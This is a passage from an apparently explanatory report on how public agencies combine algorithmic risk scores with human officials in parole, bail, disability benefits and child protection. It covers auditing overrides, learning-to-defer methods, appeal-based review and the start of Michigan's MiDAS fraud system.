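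A board can also be consistently too strict. Laqueur and Copus (2024) studied parole in New York and concluded that the board was keeping many low-risk people in prison past their minimum sentences. They estimated that it could have more than doubled the release rate without raising the arrest rate among the people released. A model of the board's usual decisions would have classified most of those denials as normal. Laqueur and Copus could find the problem only by predicting arrests, which brings back the difficulties of measurement and selective labels. Their proposal for appeals avoids those difficulties because it doesn't use outcomes, but without outcomes a check can't detect an error that all the decision-makers share.

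A similar problem could arise in California, where the law requires the board to "normally" grant parole and to refuse only if the candidate poses an unreasonable risk to public safety. The board's grant rate is 20%. It may still be following the law, since many candidates may pose such a risk, but a model trained on these hearings will predict denial as the normal result. Besides flagging individual cases, Bell and colleagues therefore want to publish the factors that drive decisions across thousands of hearings, so that legislators and the public can judge the system as a whole.

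An unusual decision may also be right, perhaps because one judge takes seriously a kind of evidence that colleagues dismiss. Copus replies that people readily imagine themselves as that brave judge, but that an injustice nobody notices is a more realistic worry. Flagging a decision leads only to a review, and the reviewer may agree with the judge. Laqueur and Copus add that the model can keep up with changing views because it learns from judges' recent decisions.

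That works only if judges don't change their decisions to avoid flags. If a judge who expects a flag on every unusual grant starts refusing those claims, the next version of the model will learn from the refusals and flag the remaining grants more strongly. An agency can reduce this pressure on judges by keeping flags out of performance reviews. It can also mix flagged cases with randomly chosen ones and not tell reviewers which are which. Reviewers then can't be swayed by a high score, and the agency can see whether flagged decisions contain more mistakes than others.

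### Defects in the written reasoning

The US Social Security Administration's Insight software checks the text of disability decisions for about 30 possible problems. It extracts the findings and reasons from each decision and combines them with the agency's records about the claimant. Glaze, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication*, give the example of a decision that cites a rule about age, which the software can check against the claimant's date of birth. Such checks are feasible because the agency requires officials to answer the same questions in the same order in every decision, starting with whether the claimant is working.

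In hearing offices, writers who draft decisions from an administrative law judge's instructions can run the Insight software before the judge issues the decision. At the Appeals Council, which reviews those judges' decisions, analysts run it on decisions already issued. Insight doesn't propose a result or a correction, and staff see an on-screen reminder that a flag is only a starting point.

The agency was more cautious about predicting outcomes. Its appeals office built a model to estimate which pending claims were likely to succeed and moved those claims up the queue, but it did not show adjudicators the predictions, to avoid influencing them.

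The most complete figures on Insight come from a 2019 audit by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *The Social Security Administration's Use of Insight Software to Identify Potential Anomalies*. It describes an internal study of about 50,000 cases from the first five months when all Appeals Council analysts had the option of using the software. They used it 55 to 60% of the time.

| | Insight users | Non-users |
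|---|---|---|
| Errors recorded per case | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Cases sent back to the analyst for more work | 12.6% | 21.5% |

Users also took 4.7 fewer days per case. But use was voluntary, so more careful analysts may have been more likely to choose the software, or analysts may have skipped it in awkward cases. The agency could have tested this by giving the software to a random half of analysts first. In a second internal study, two of the flags were right more than 86% of the time. Up to one in seven were therefore wrong, which is tolerable only if staff check each flag.

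There is less evidence from hearing offices. The agency expected better drafts to mean that the Appeals Council sent fewer cases back to judges. It counted 6,636 uses of Insight between April and August 2018 and tallied the flags, but it didn't compare decisions written with and without the software or track how many came back. It had spent more than $3.4 million on Insight, and the inspector general could not determine whether decisions in hearing offices had improved. The agency replied that Insight couldn't guarantee fewer returned cases because many other factors affect them. Those factors are a good reason to use a comparison group, but the agency should still have counted the returned cases.

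The auditors also surveyed staff. Of the 274 respondents who had used Insight, 74% found its flags useful, but 71 people commented that the flags were inaccurate or needed improvement. One said the software had missed several legal errors in a decision. Another said it had flagged the assessment of what a claimant could still do at work, even though the text followed the appeals office's own feedback.

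At the time, staff in the appeals office had written and checked the flags, but the department responsible for disability policy had not reviewed them, so when a writer disputed a flag, it was unclear whose reading of the rule was the agency's. The inspector general recommended that the policy department review the flags, that the agency measure whether Insight was meeting its goals, and that the agency decide whether to require analysts to use Insight. The agency agreed to all three recommendations.

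Insight also suited staff at the appeals office better than staff in hearing operations. At the appeals office, 75 of 204 users said it made them faster and 15 said it made them slower. In hearing operations, seven of 70 users said it made them faster and 16 said it made them slower. One user pointed out that most of the feedback arrives after the draft is complete, so acting on it means rewriting.

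Hearing offices nevertheless made Insight compulsory for writers, though at first only for decisions fully in the claimant's favour. Requiring the check only for these decisions does more to protect public money than to protect claimants. The agency planned to extend the requirement to refusals.

Glaze and colleagues report that by 2022 staff at both levels had the software, and that internal studies still associated it with better and faster work, though formal evaluations of its effect on accuracy and returned cases remained limited. They also report that nearly all the errors the appeals office found were inadvertent. Adjudicators had taken shortcuts that usually, but not always, led to an acceptable result. This is encouraging for a tool that leaves corrections to staff, because people usually want to fix inadvertent errors.

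Correcting the text of a decision may leave a wrong result in place. Suppose a flag shows that a refusal of disability benefits never explains why the judge rejected a doctor's opinion. The writer can add an explanation without changing the result. The refusal is then more likely to survive an appeal, whether or not the claimant can work, and an agency that counts only cases returned on appeal will record an improvement. The agency should therefore also count how often a flag leads to a different result, and have someone decide a sample of the corrected cases afresh.

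### When a judge must answer for a departure

In China, courts use software to check a judge's draft before the judgment is final. Luo describes this process in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, drawing on fieldwork and court documents. Judges must search for similar past cases before ruling, and internal court authorities often define what counts as similar. The software warns a judge when a draft departs from earlier rulings or administrative guidelines, and some platforms propose a correction. The judge must justify the departure to the court's leadership before going ahead. Some courts are also experimenting with software that drafts the whole judgment.

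These courts handle millions of cases a year, and officials justify the reforms on grounds of efficiency, transparency and modernisation. Luo argues that the reforms also tighten control over judges, and quotes one provincial high court describing a move to "algorithm-watching-person". Luo gives no figures for how often alerts appear or how often judges back down, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

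| Check | Who sees the flag | Who must respond | Can the official stand firm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laqueur and Copus's proposal | The reviewing court | The reviewing court | Yes, unless the review overturns the decision |
| Insight in hearing offices | The writer, before the decision goes out | The writer considers it but owes nobody an explanation | Yes |
| Insight on appeal | The analyst reviewing the decision | The analyst, before making a recommendation | Yes, unless the Appeals Council changes the decision or sends it back |
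| Chinese deviation alerts | The judge, while drafting | The judge, to the court's leadership | Only after justifying the departure |

Laqueur and Copus's check and the Chinese alerts could use the same statistics, but they place the burden of persuasion on different people. Under Laqueur and Copus's proposal, a judge who departs from the usual result owes no extra explanation, and the reviewer has to find something wrong with the decision. A Chinese judge has to convince a superior before departing from the usual result. As with Kentucky's bail recommendations, only one choice takes extra effort, and here it is the choice to depart from the usual result.

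On an ordinary appeal, the parties can read the judge's reasons and argue about them. They also lose that chance in the exchange between judge and leadership, which takes place before there is a judgment to appeal. Luo adds that appeals mean less when the first decision already carries the authority of the algorithm.

Early alerts also make the measure they depend on less reliable. If judges revise their drafts to match similar cases before issuing their decisions, the next set of similar cases will look more uniform than the judges' real opinions are. Agreement among those cases is then no longer good evidence that several judges independently reached the same answer.

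An agency that wants to warn officials before they sign should limit the warnings to defects the officials can check against the file, such as applying a rule meant for a different age group. It is better for the agency to report departures from colleagues' practice after the decision is issued, and it should send those reports to a reviewer who has no power over the official's career.

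## Finding out whether overrides help

An agency can easily count how often officials override a model, but the count doesn't show whether the overrides improve decisions. Suppose a model recommends "award" or "refuse" for 1,000 benefit claims and gets 100 of them wrong. Four examiners each handle the same claims.

| Examiner | Overrides | Right | Wrong | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
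| Overrides rarely, on strong evidence | 10 | 9 | 1 | 92 |
| Overrides often, with some skill | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| Overrides often, at random | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 |

With only two possible answers, a right override removes an error and a wrong one adds an error, so

errors left = model's errors − right overrides + wrong overrides.

Overriding helps only if more than half of the overrides are right. The last two examiners have the same override rate, but one leaves more than twice as many errors as the other. The examiner who never overrides may have read every file and agreed with the model each time, or may not have opened any of them.

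An agency can tell these explanations apart only if it keeps the right records.

| Possible explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The model is good and officials agree with it | A careful recheck of followed recommendations finds few mistakes |
| Officials follow the model passively | The recheck finds mistakes that anyone reading the file could have caught |
| Officials know facts the model lacks | Officials name those facts, and their decisions turn out better than the model's would have |
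| Officials are prejudiced | They override against one group more often at the same score, without better results |
| Officials are stricter or more lenient than the model's threshold | Most overrides go in one direction and involve scores near the threshold |
| Officials have another aim | Overrides depend on something other than risk, such as the person's youth |

For every case, including those where the official agreed, the log should contain the score and recommendation the official saw, the final decision and who made it. The official should name the fact or aim behind each override. The agency can add the outcome later, or note that nobody can observe it. It should also store the inputs exactly as the model received them, because records change and a score recalculated a year later may differ from the one the official saw.

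### Separating skill from strictness

A judge who jails more people than the model recommends may still rank defendants by risk in the same order as the model. To find out whether overrides show good judgement, a researcher has to separate differences in how the judge and the model rank defendants from differences in strictness.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges' overrides in 37,855 bail cases from a large mid-Atlantic US city, decided by 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool recommended detention for about 16% of defendants and release for the rest. Judges overrode 12% of the release recommendations and 54% of the detention recommendations.

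Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the model at that judge's own release rate. In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or are under arrest again before trial, a failure rate of 15%. If the 80 defendants with the lowest scores would have produced only ten failures, the model's rate is 12.5%. The effect of the judge's discretion is then

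judge's failure rate − model's failure rate at the same release rate = 2.5 percentage points.

A judge who is stricter than the model but ranks defendants in the same order gets a difference of zero.

The model's failure rate depends partly on people whom the judge jailed, so the selective labels problem arises again. Angelova and colleagues addressed it using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges. They took all defendants below a given score and plotted each judge's failure rate against the share of those defendants the judge released. Some judges released nearly all of them. The researchers then extended the line through these points to a release rate of 100% to estimate the failure rate if every defendant below that score had been released. Repeating this for different scores gives the model's failure rate at different release rates.

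On average, the judges' failure rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the model's, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the model and 10% did better. About 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random, although the margin of error runs from roughly 42% to 97%.

These results depend heavily on extending the line. Without it, under best-case and worst-case assumptions about everyone in jail, the share of judges who did worse than the model could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. A more cautious version extends the line only as far as the most lenient judge and makes the same assumptions about the remaining defendants. In that version, at least 87% of judges still did worse. Results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent arrests, or weighted each kind of failure by its cost to society.

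They found that the failure rate among people whom judges released was 15.9%, but that it would have been an estimated 14.7% if judges had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have increased the total number of failures, from about 13 per 100 defendants to nearly 15, because judges released only 83% of defendants.

### What the better judges did differently

Angelova and colleagues could not reliably identify the top 10% of judges, because the estimate for each judge was too uncertain. They split the judges into those with at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the model and the rest. The first group's failure rate was on average 3.5 points above the model's, and the rest had an average rate 1.5 points below it. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half fairly well, so the differences were not just luck.

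The better judges overrode the model about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants with similar records, so a manager could not have identified them from the override rate alone. Experience, gender and political party made no clear difference either, although former police officers were less likely to be in the better group.

The better and weaker judges differed in how they used facts outside the model. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address or a missing telephone number, neither of which predicted failure well, and too little to warnings from court staff, which did. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put less weight on race and more on mental health, drug problems and money.

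The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. Judges who had just handled a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a very serious violent crime sometimes became stricter with unrelated defendants. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The weaker judges' extra caution did not noticeably reduce the failure rate among the people they released.

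Some of the better judges' advantage may have come from the conditions they set after deciding to release someone. At the same risk score, they were 13 percentage points more likely to order supervision and 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions, while the weaker judges used money bail more. If supervision or treatment prevents failures, a judge can get better results than the model without predicting any better. An agency should therefore record the conditions attached to a decision as well as the decision.

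### When officials know something the model does not

The bail judges had little extra information. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. Child-protection screeners often have much more information than the model, because they have just heard what the caller is worried about.

A software fault in Allegheny County let researchers study what screeners do when a score is wrong. Some database queries wrongly returned zero, so the tool showed some scores that were too low or too high, although most were close to correct. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners saw between August 2016 and December 2017. They left out reports that screeners had to investigate by law.

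Screeners investigated 66% of the reports that the tool flagged for mandatory investigation, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. The families with understated scores seemed to need more help, since after an investigation the county opened a case for more than half of them, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

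This doesn't show that screeners recognised a faulty score, because someone who read the file and gave the score little weight would have produced much the same pattern. But screeners didn't ignore the tool completely. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports whose correct score called for a mandatory investigation, up from 58% before. The safeguard was also far from complete, because more than half of the families flagged by mistake were still investigated.

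De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons why screeners coped as well as they did. The screeners could look up a family's correct history in the county's own records, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. An agency that hires staff after introducing a model could build the same skill by training them on files without scores.

### Using a score without following it

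*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a trial in one Colorado county that covered 4,681 children between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a randomly chosen group of families, the team could see a risk score much like Allegheny County's. The model did not use what the caller had just reported, so the team clearly had information to add. The score came without a recommendation, so strictly speaking there was nothing to override. The trial tested whether social workers could use a score well when they were free to disregard it.

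Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to follow the children. Where teams had access to the score, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about three fewer per 100 children. That result narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 43% to a rise of 2%. An index combining six kinds of hospital visit linked to maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (a measure of how much children's results vary), which just meets the standard (p = 0.046).

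Whether or not they had the tool's scores, teams investigated about 30% of children and didn't investigate high-scoring children much more often than others. With the tool, they seem to have chosen different children within each range of scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6% without the tool. The children they didn't investigate also had less trouble afterwards, which suggests that the teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

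The teams' notes offer a possible explanation. When the score was available, workers wrote slightly more about siblings, custody, and how a family's situation had changed over time. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved them the work of piecing together a long history and left them more attention for the new report. The benefit was concentrated in complicated cases, such as those where the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

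The improvement is still large enough to treat with some caution. If the tool redirected investigations to ten children in every 100, each change would have to improve the index by an average of about half a standard deviation. That is roughly the difference between children who later went into foster care and the other children in the trial. One well-chosen visit might achieve this by preventing a severe injury, but it is a lot to expect of an average visit.

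#### Would the model have done better alone?

The county could not legally leave decisions to the model, so Grimon and Mills estimated the results of doing so from families whose scores the teams had not seen. They assumed that, under the model, the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores.

| Team without the score | Model | Outcome used in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
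| Investigated | Would investigate | The recorded outcome |
| Did not investigate | Would not investigate | The recorded outcome |
| Investigated | Would not investigate | The recorded outcome, assuming the child would have been just as safe without a visit |
| Did not investigate | Would investigate | The recorded outcome, improved by an assumed benefit from a visit |

The third row favours the model, because it assumes the model never does harm by leaving a child alone. Even so, teams with the score did better than the model alone unless a visit had a very large benefit, about one standard deviation or more. But the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The trial gives stronger evidence that the score helped the teams than that teams with the score did better than the model alone.

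Grimon and Mills also asked whether the county should require an investigation for the highest scores, as Allegheny County does by default. They looked at later harm among children with a score of 20 who were not investigated. It was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams worked without the tool, but 0.1 above when they had it. Teams with the tool were apparently already finding many of the children whom a mandatory rule would have caught.

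### When officials have another aim

An override can be sensible even if it makes the predicted outcome more likely. In July 2002, Virginia introduced a risk score for people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offences for whom the sentencing guidelines would normally recommend jail or prison. For defendants with low scores, the form recommended an alternative such as probation or a shorter sentence. The state set the cutoff to include the quarter with the lowest risk.

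*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges followed this recommendation in only 44% of cases. The recommendation still had some effect. Defendants who barely qualified for it were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who barely missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But the overall use of jail and prison did not fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending declined.

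To find out why judges departed from the recommendations, Stevenson and Doleac built another model to predict reoffending from recorded facts. If judges were correcting mistakes in the official score, they should have been more lenient with people the new model rated as lower risk. They weren't, but they may have known facts about risk that neither model used.

Age mattered much more. Among people with the same risk score and the same guideline sentence, judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to choose an alternative to jail or prison for defendants under 23. The score counted youth against defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous terms in adult jail or prison added only nine. Young people reoffend more often, but courts have traditionally held them less to blame, so a judge who is lenient with them may still understand the risk.

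If judges had followed the score fully, the chance of jail or prison for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by 4. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that following the score strictly would have put fewer people in jail or prison overall but lengthened young people's sentences. Judging whether that is a good trade-off takes more than counting reconvictions.

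Among defendants who did not receive the recommendation, judges were about three percentage points less likely to choose an alternative for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same scores and guideline sentences. Mercy alone therefore does not explain how judges used their discretion. An agency that accepts "other aims" as an explanation for overrides needs to know what those aims are and whether officials apply them equally.

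Officials also need to know which factors the score already includes. Prison Policy Initiative's *Breaking open the "black box"* (2018) describes a survey in which only 29% of Virginia judges were very familiar with their risk tool. A judge who believes that youth should count in a person's favour, but doesn't know that it raises the score, may unknowingly give a young person a harsher sentence because of their age.

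In child protection, the aim may be to investigate the families who would benefit most. Suppose one child has a 40% risk of removal, but a caseworker already visits the family, so another investigation would reduce the risk by only one percentage point. Another child has a 15% risk, which an investigation would reduce by five points. A screener who picks the second child has a good reason to depart from the risk ranking. This may partly explain the Colorado results, since 30% of the children with the highest score had already had an investigation in the previous year.

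In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, bail judges could legally consider only missed hearings and new crimes. Sympathy for a defendant's youth can be a proper reason for an override at sentencing, but a bail judge there who released a defendant for that reason would have been pursuing an aim that the law excluded.

### Effort, blame and discussion

Override rates also depend on how hard it is to override. In Virginia, judges could reject a recommended alternative to jail or prison without giving a reason, because the usual sentence still complied with the guidelines. In Allegheny County, a screener who wanted to skip a mandatory investigation had to persuade a supervisor. Agreement was low in Virginia and higher in Allegheny, which may reflect these procedures more than the quality of the models.

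Fear of blame can also change decisions. In 2001, Virginia introduced a separate tool for sex offenders that allowed judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores but offered no special leniency for low scores. Yet after its introduction, people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences became about 24% shorter. Several judges told Stevenson and Doleac that a low score made leniency safer for them, because they could point to it if the person reoffended. Albright gives a similar explanation for the effect of Kentucky's bail recommendations.

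However, blame can't be the whole explanation. In a later article on the same tool, *The Counterintuitive Consequences of Sex Offender Risk Assessments at Sentencing*, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) report that sentences for sexual assault became longer. An agency should therefore examine leniency and severity separately for each type of case, since an average could hide changes in opposite directions.

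The Colorado teams may also have benefited from discussing each family until everyone agreed. A worker who wanted to disregard a high score had to explain why to colleagues who had heard the same report. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study, by contrast, decided alone and quickly. Larger Colorado teams using the score made more equal decisions across some groups, but the county did not assign team sizes at random, so other differences between the teams may explain this. Nobody has yet tested the same model with individuals and groups in a public agency to see how much discussion matters.

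These differences help reconcile the four sets of results. Most bail judges had few useful extra facts, little time and a single lawful aim, and their overrides usually made predictions worse. The child-protection screeners had a fresh report from a caller and, in Colorado, could debate the case with colleagues. Virginia's judges were often pursuing an aim that the score did not measure. The studies also made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues compared the model alone with judges who saw the score, while the Colorado trial mainly compared teams with and without a score, which is an easier test for people using a score to pass.

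### Overrides whose results nobody sees

Officials can't easily learn from their overrides, because they may never find out whether the model was right. The override rates from the mid-Atlantic city imply roughly the following for every 1,000 defendants.

| Model recommends | Judge's decision | Defendants | Can anyone see whether the defendant fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 739 | Yes |
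| Release | Detain | 101 | No |
| Detain | Release | 86 | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | 74 | No |

In more than half of the overrides, the judge jailed someone whom the model would have released, so no one can see whether that person would have done well if released. Mistaken releases can be seen, although the judge who made one may not learn of it if a different judge holds the next hearing. Officials who learn only from the mistakes they notice can easily conclude that their harsh overrides were right and their lenient ones were wrong.

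An auditor can misread even the visible outcomes. In Angelova and colleagues' data, people released against a recommendation to detain were 14.8 percentage points more likely to fail than people released in line with the model. That gap alone doesn't show that the lenient overrides were bad, because the model had already placed the people released by override in its highest-risk group. Even if a judge released only the safest people in that group, they could still fail more often than defendants with low scores.

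Other services miss different outcomes. If a screener dismisses a report against the model's advice, the agency may learn of later harm only if someone calls again or, as in Colorado, if it can link its files to hospital records. If an examiner refuses a claim against the model's advice, the claimant may appeal. Hardly anyone appeals against an award, so appeals rarely reveal awards made by mistake.

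Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the characteristics of released defendants who went on to fail. This feedback would be more useful if it also covered those who did not fail. If 40% of each group were homeless, for example, homelessness would not help predict failure, but a judge who saw only the figure for those who failed could mistake it for an important warning sign.

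Once an agency learns which extra facts help, it has to decide whether to put them in the model. Angelova and colleagues favour including the facts that the best judges use. Grimon and Mills think that keeping some information out of the Colorado model may have helped, because it reminded workers that they had something to contribute. The right choice probably depends on how consistently staff can record the fact. They can record a defendant's drug diagnosis in much the same way each time, so a model could use it. The details of a new allegation are harder to record in a few checkboxes, and an official may use them better than a model would.

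### Auditing an override log

An agency can audit its overrides once or twice a year with the following procedure.

1. **Agree on what counts as a good override.** Before looking at results, list the outcomes that matter and the other aims the law allows officials to consider. Otherwise it is too easy to invent a justification for whatever the log contains.

2. **Check the scores.** Recalculate a random sample from the stored inputs, and compare those inputs with the original records. Recalculation alone will not reveal a fault like Allegheny's, because the model may have received zeros and processed them correctly.

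3. **Separate the overrides by direction and score.** Compare officials with similar cases at similar rates of release, award or investigation, so that the audit doesn't mistake strictness for poor judgement.

4. **Have colleagues decide a sample afresh.** Draw random samples of harsh overrides, lenient overrides and followed recommendations. Give reviewers the file without the score or the first decision, and include only facts that were available at the time. The followed recommendations are essential, because they are the only place to find mistakes that a passive official let through.

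5. **Add the outcomes where anyone can observe them.** Compare them with outcomes for other people with the same score. Mark the rest "unknown" instead of counting them as successes, and use the fresh decisions to learn what they can about those cases.

6. **Compare groups at the same score.** If officials make more harsh overrides for one group, read a sample of those files to see whether the stated reasons are true and whether officials accept the same reasons for everyone. Do this for lenient overrides too.

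7. **Evaluate reasons before evaluating people.** To distinguish a true success rate of 60% from one of 50%, with the customary 80% chance of detecting the difference, an auditor needs about 194 overrides. Few officials will have that many in a year, but an agency can pool everyone's overrides that cite "recent hospital stay", for example, and find out whether that reason usually holds up.

8. **Change one thing and test it.** If a reason often leads to mistakes, the agency might ask for a colleague's opinion whenever an official gives it. Introducing the new step in a random half of such cases shows whether it prevents mistakes or merely discourages officials from writing down their real reasons.

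## Dividing cases between the model and officials

In most designs described so far, an official decides or reviews every case. An agency can save much more of its officials' time by letting the model settle some cases alone and giving officials the rest. The law sometimes restricts fully automated decisions (see "Giving the official real power to decide"). Where it allows them, the agency has to choose which cases the model settles and what people can do if the model decides their case wrongly.

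### The assignment rule

To keep total costs as low as possible, an agency should send a case to an official when

official's expected error cost + cost of the official's attention < model's expected error cost.

The expected error cost is the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would do. Suppose a wrong decision does $1,000 of harm and paying an official to read a file costs $60 (both figures are invented). On a hard claim, the model has a 25% chance of being wrong, so its expected error cost is $250. An official with a 10% chance of being wrong has an expected error cost of $100, which comes to $160 with the reading, so the official should decide the claim. On an easy claim, where the model is wrong 2% of the time, its expected error cost is $20. The model should decide that claim even if officials never made mistakes, because having one read the file would cost $60.

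Suppose an agency has 10,000 claims. The model decides the 7,000 easy ones with a 2% error rate, and officials decide the 3,000 hard ones with a 10% error rate, for a total of 140 + 300 = 440 errors. If the model also decided the hard claims, with a 25% error rate, the total would be 140 + 750 = 890.

A claim being hard for the model is not enough reason to send it to an official, because the rule compares the model with the official and some claims are hard for both. Here are the same claims in more detail.

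| Claims | Number | Errors if the model decides | Errors if officials decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 7,000 | 140 (2%) | 280 (4%) |
| Hard, with long medical letters | 2,000 | 640 (32%) | 100 (5%) |
| Hard, with very little in the file | 1,000 | 110 (11%) | 200 (20%) |

Officials are much better than the model at reading the letters, but they do worse than the model when the file is nearly empty. If they take only the claims with letters, the total falls from 440 errors to 350, and officials read 1,000 fewer files. (It might be better still to ask those 1,000 claimants for more evidence.)

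To use the rule, an agency has to know how often its officials and the model are each wrong on each type of claim. It also has to keep checking these error rates, because once the model settles all the easy claims, nobody would notice if its error rate there rose from 2% to 6%. Sending officials a few hundred randomly chosen easy claims each year, without the model's answers, would reveal a change of that size if the officials checked them carefully. It would also remind officials what an ordinary claim looks like.

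### Teaching a model when to defer

Methods called "learning to defer" train a model to make this comparison itself. The training data must contain the facts of each past case, the right answer and the answer an official gave. For a benefit claim, the model would score three options, "award", "refuse" and "defer", and act on the one with the highest score. If that is "defer", the claim goes to an official.

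Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out the standard training formula, which for a single claim is

loss = −log(share for the right answer) − c × log(share for "defer"),

where the shares are the three scores rescaled to add up to 1, and c is 1 if the official got the claim right and 0 if not. Training makes the loss as small as it can. It therefore raises the share for the right answer on every claim, and the share for "defer" on claims that officials got right.

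In a group of claims that look alike to the model, 75% might deserve an award, while officials decide 90% of the group correctly. With enough data, the model's shares for "award", "refuse" and "defer" settle in the proportions 75 : 25 : 90, or about 39%, 13% and 47%. The model defers because that option has the largest share. If officials were right only 70% of the time, the proportions would be 75 : 25 : 70, and the model would award the claims itself. This is the assignment rule for the special case in which deferring puts no burden on officials' attention and every mistake does equal harm. Neither condition holds for benefit claims, so an agency would have to account for both the burden on officials and the differences in harm.

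The idea goes back to a 1957 paper by Chow on machines that read printed characters and could reject unclear ones. Such a machine uses only its own uncertainty, so it would refer both groups of hard claims in the table to officials. In 2018, Madras and colleagues added the strengths and biases of the person who receives the case, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag derived the formula above. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes learning to defer from simply declining to answer by this explicit model of the human expert.

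A model that defers hands the whole decision to an official, even though it may need only one fact from them. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) proposes training two models, one that uses the ordinary data and one that also uses an expert's input, and a rule for when to consult the second. In a benefits office, an examiner might only need to record whether a doctor's letter supports the claim. That could take less time than a full decision, but it leaves the examiner with less say over the result.

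### When officials differ, tire or change

A model that learns from all officials' answers together learns to defer as if every official had average accuracy. If one examiner decides 95% of hard claims correctly and another 75%, the average is 85%. A model that is right on 80% of those claims will defer to both examiners, although it would do better than the second.

Training on each examiner's answers separately takes much more data. Bary, Macq and Petit (2025), in *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, note that existing methods need examples labelled by every expert and extensive retraining when the experts change. In their alternative, the model lists the plausible answers and passes the case to the expert who is best at telling them apart. This needed up to 91.3% fewer labels per expert and was about as accurate when data were scarce. The tests used image tasks with many possible answers.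 When the only answers are "award" and "refuse", every uncertain claim has the same two plausible answers, so the method would probably keep choosing the same examiner.

Officials' accuracy also varies during the day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly read 83% of healthy scans in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. Their own method takes the time and the expert's recent performance into account when deciding whether to defer. They tested it with three simulated experts whose accuracy varied like that of real people labelling pictures. With the least steady expert, the method got 93.7% of answers right, compared with 90.4% for a fixed deferral rule. With the steadiest, the gain was about one percentage point.

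Most of the gain came from learning the expert's usual pattern over a session. Withholding all information about recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. This matters for a benefits agency, which may not learn for months whether an examiner was right. But the simulations probably overstate the method's benefit. In a second test, on chest X-rays, Mou and colleagues exaggerated the experts' decline to make differences between methods visible. They also warn that nobody has yet validated the method with real professionals, and that managers could use the accuracy records to monitor individual workers.

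Assigning cases to the model when examiners are tired is an odd way to run a public office, even if it works. Of two people with identical claims, one could get an examiner in the morning and the other the model in the afternoon. If an agency finds that its examiners make more mistakes late in the day, it should try shorter shifts or more breaks before it gives their cases to the model.

### Appeal as the only human step

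An agency can also let the model decide every case and bring in a person only when someone appeals. *How AI can learn from the law* (Cohen, Babic and colleagues, 2023) recommends this design for many uses of AI, with most of its examples from medicine. Reviewers would read far fewer cases than if they had to approve every decision. They would also see facts too rare for a model to include. For instance, a model that allocates kidneys may sensibly count distance against a patient, but a reviewer could make an exception for someone in Hawaii, who is far from almost every donor. Appeals also give people a say and may reveal what the model is missing.

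Cohen and colleagues add that people often make a model's decisions worse when they take part from the start, which fits the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. However, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence directly compares appeals with other designs.

The obvious weakness is that appeals correct only the mistakes that people appeal against. If the model wrongly refuses 100 people, 30 appeal and 80% of those succeed, 24 get their benefit and 76 stay wrongly refused. In general,

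wrongful refusals left = wrongful refusals × (1 − share who appeal × share who succeed).

Perfect reviewers would still leave 70. If 60 people were persuaded to appeal and the reviewers stayed the same, 52 would be left. An agency in this position should therefore fund help with appeals before it funds better reviewers.

Someone who appeals has usually received the notice, understood it, met the deadline and decided the benefit is worth the trouble. Illness, poor literacy or a recent move makes these steps harder, and people who need disability or unemployment benefits are more likely than most to have such problems. Cohen and colleagues note that people with more resources may appeal more, and suggest free "appeal assistants" or a payment for those who win. They also discuss fees and penalties to discourage weak appeals. These might suit a dispute between companies, but a fee would be a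 poor idea when the person appealing has just lost their income.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Evidence from Michigan suggests that the 30% in the example may be optimistic. From late 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find and punish fraud. *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes how it worked. MiDAS used fixed "logic trees" written by the agency, not machine learning. When an employer's records didn't match a claim, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It classified claimants as having committed fraud if they failed to answer within 10 days online or 14 by post. It did the same if they chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also indicated that the mistake was unintentional.

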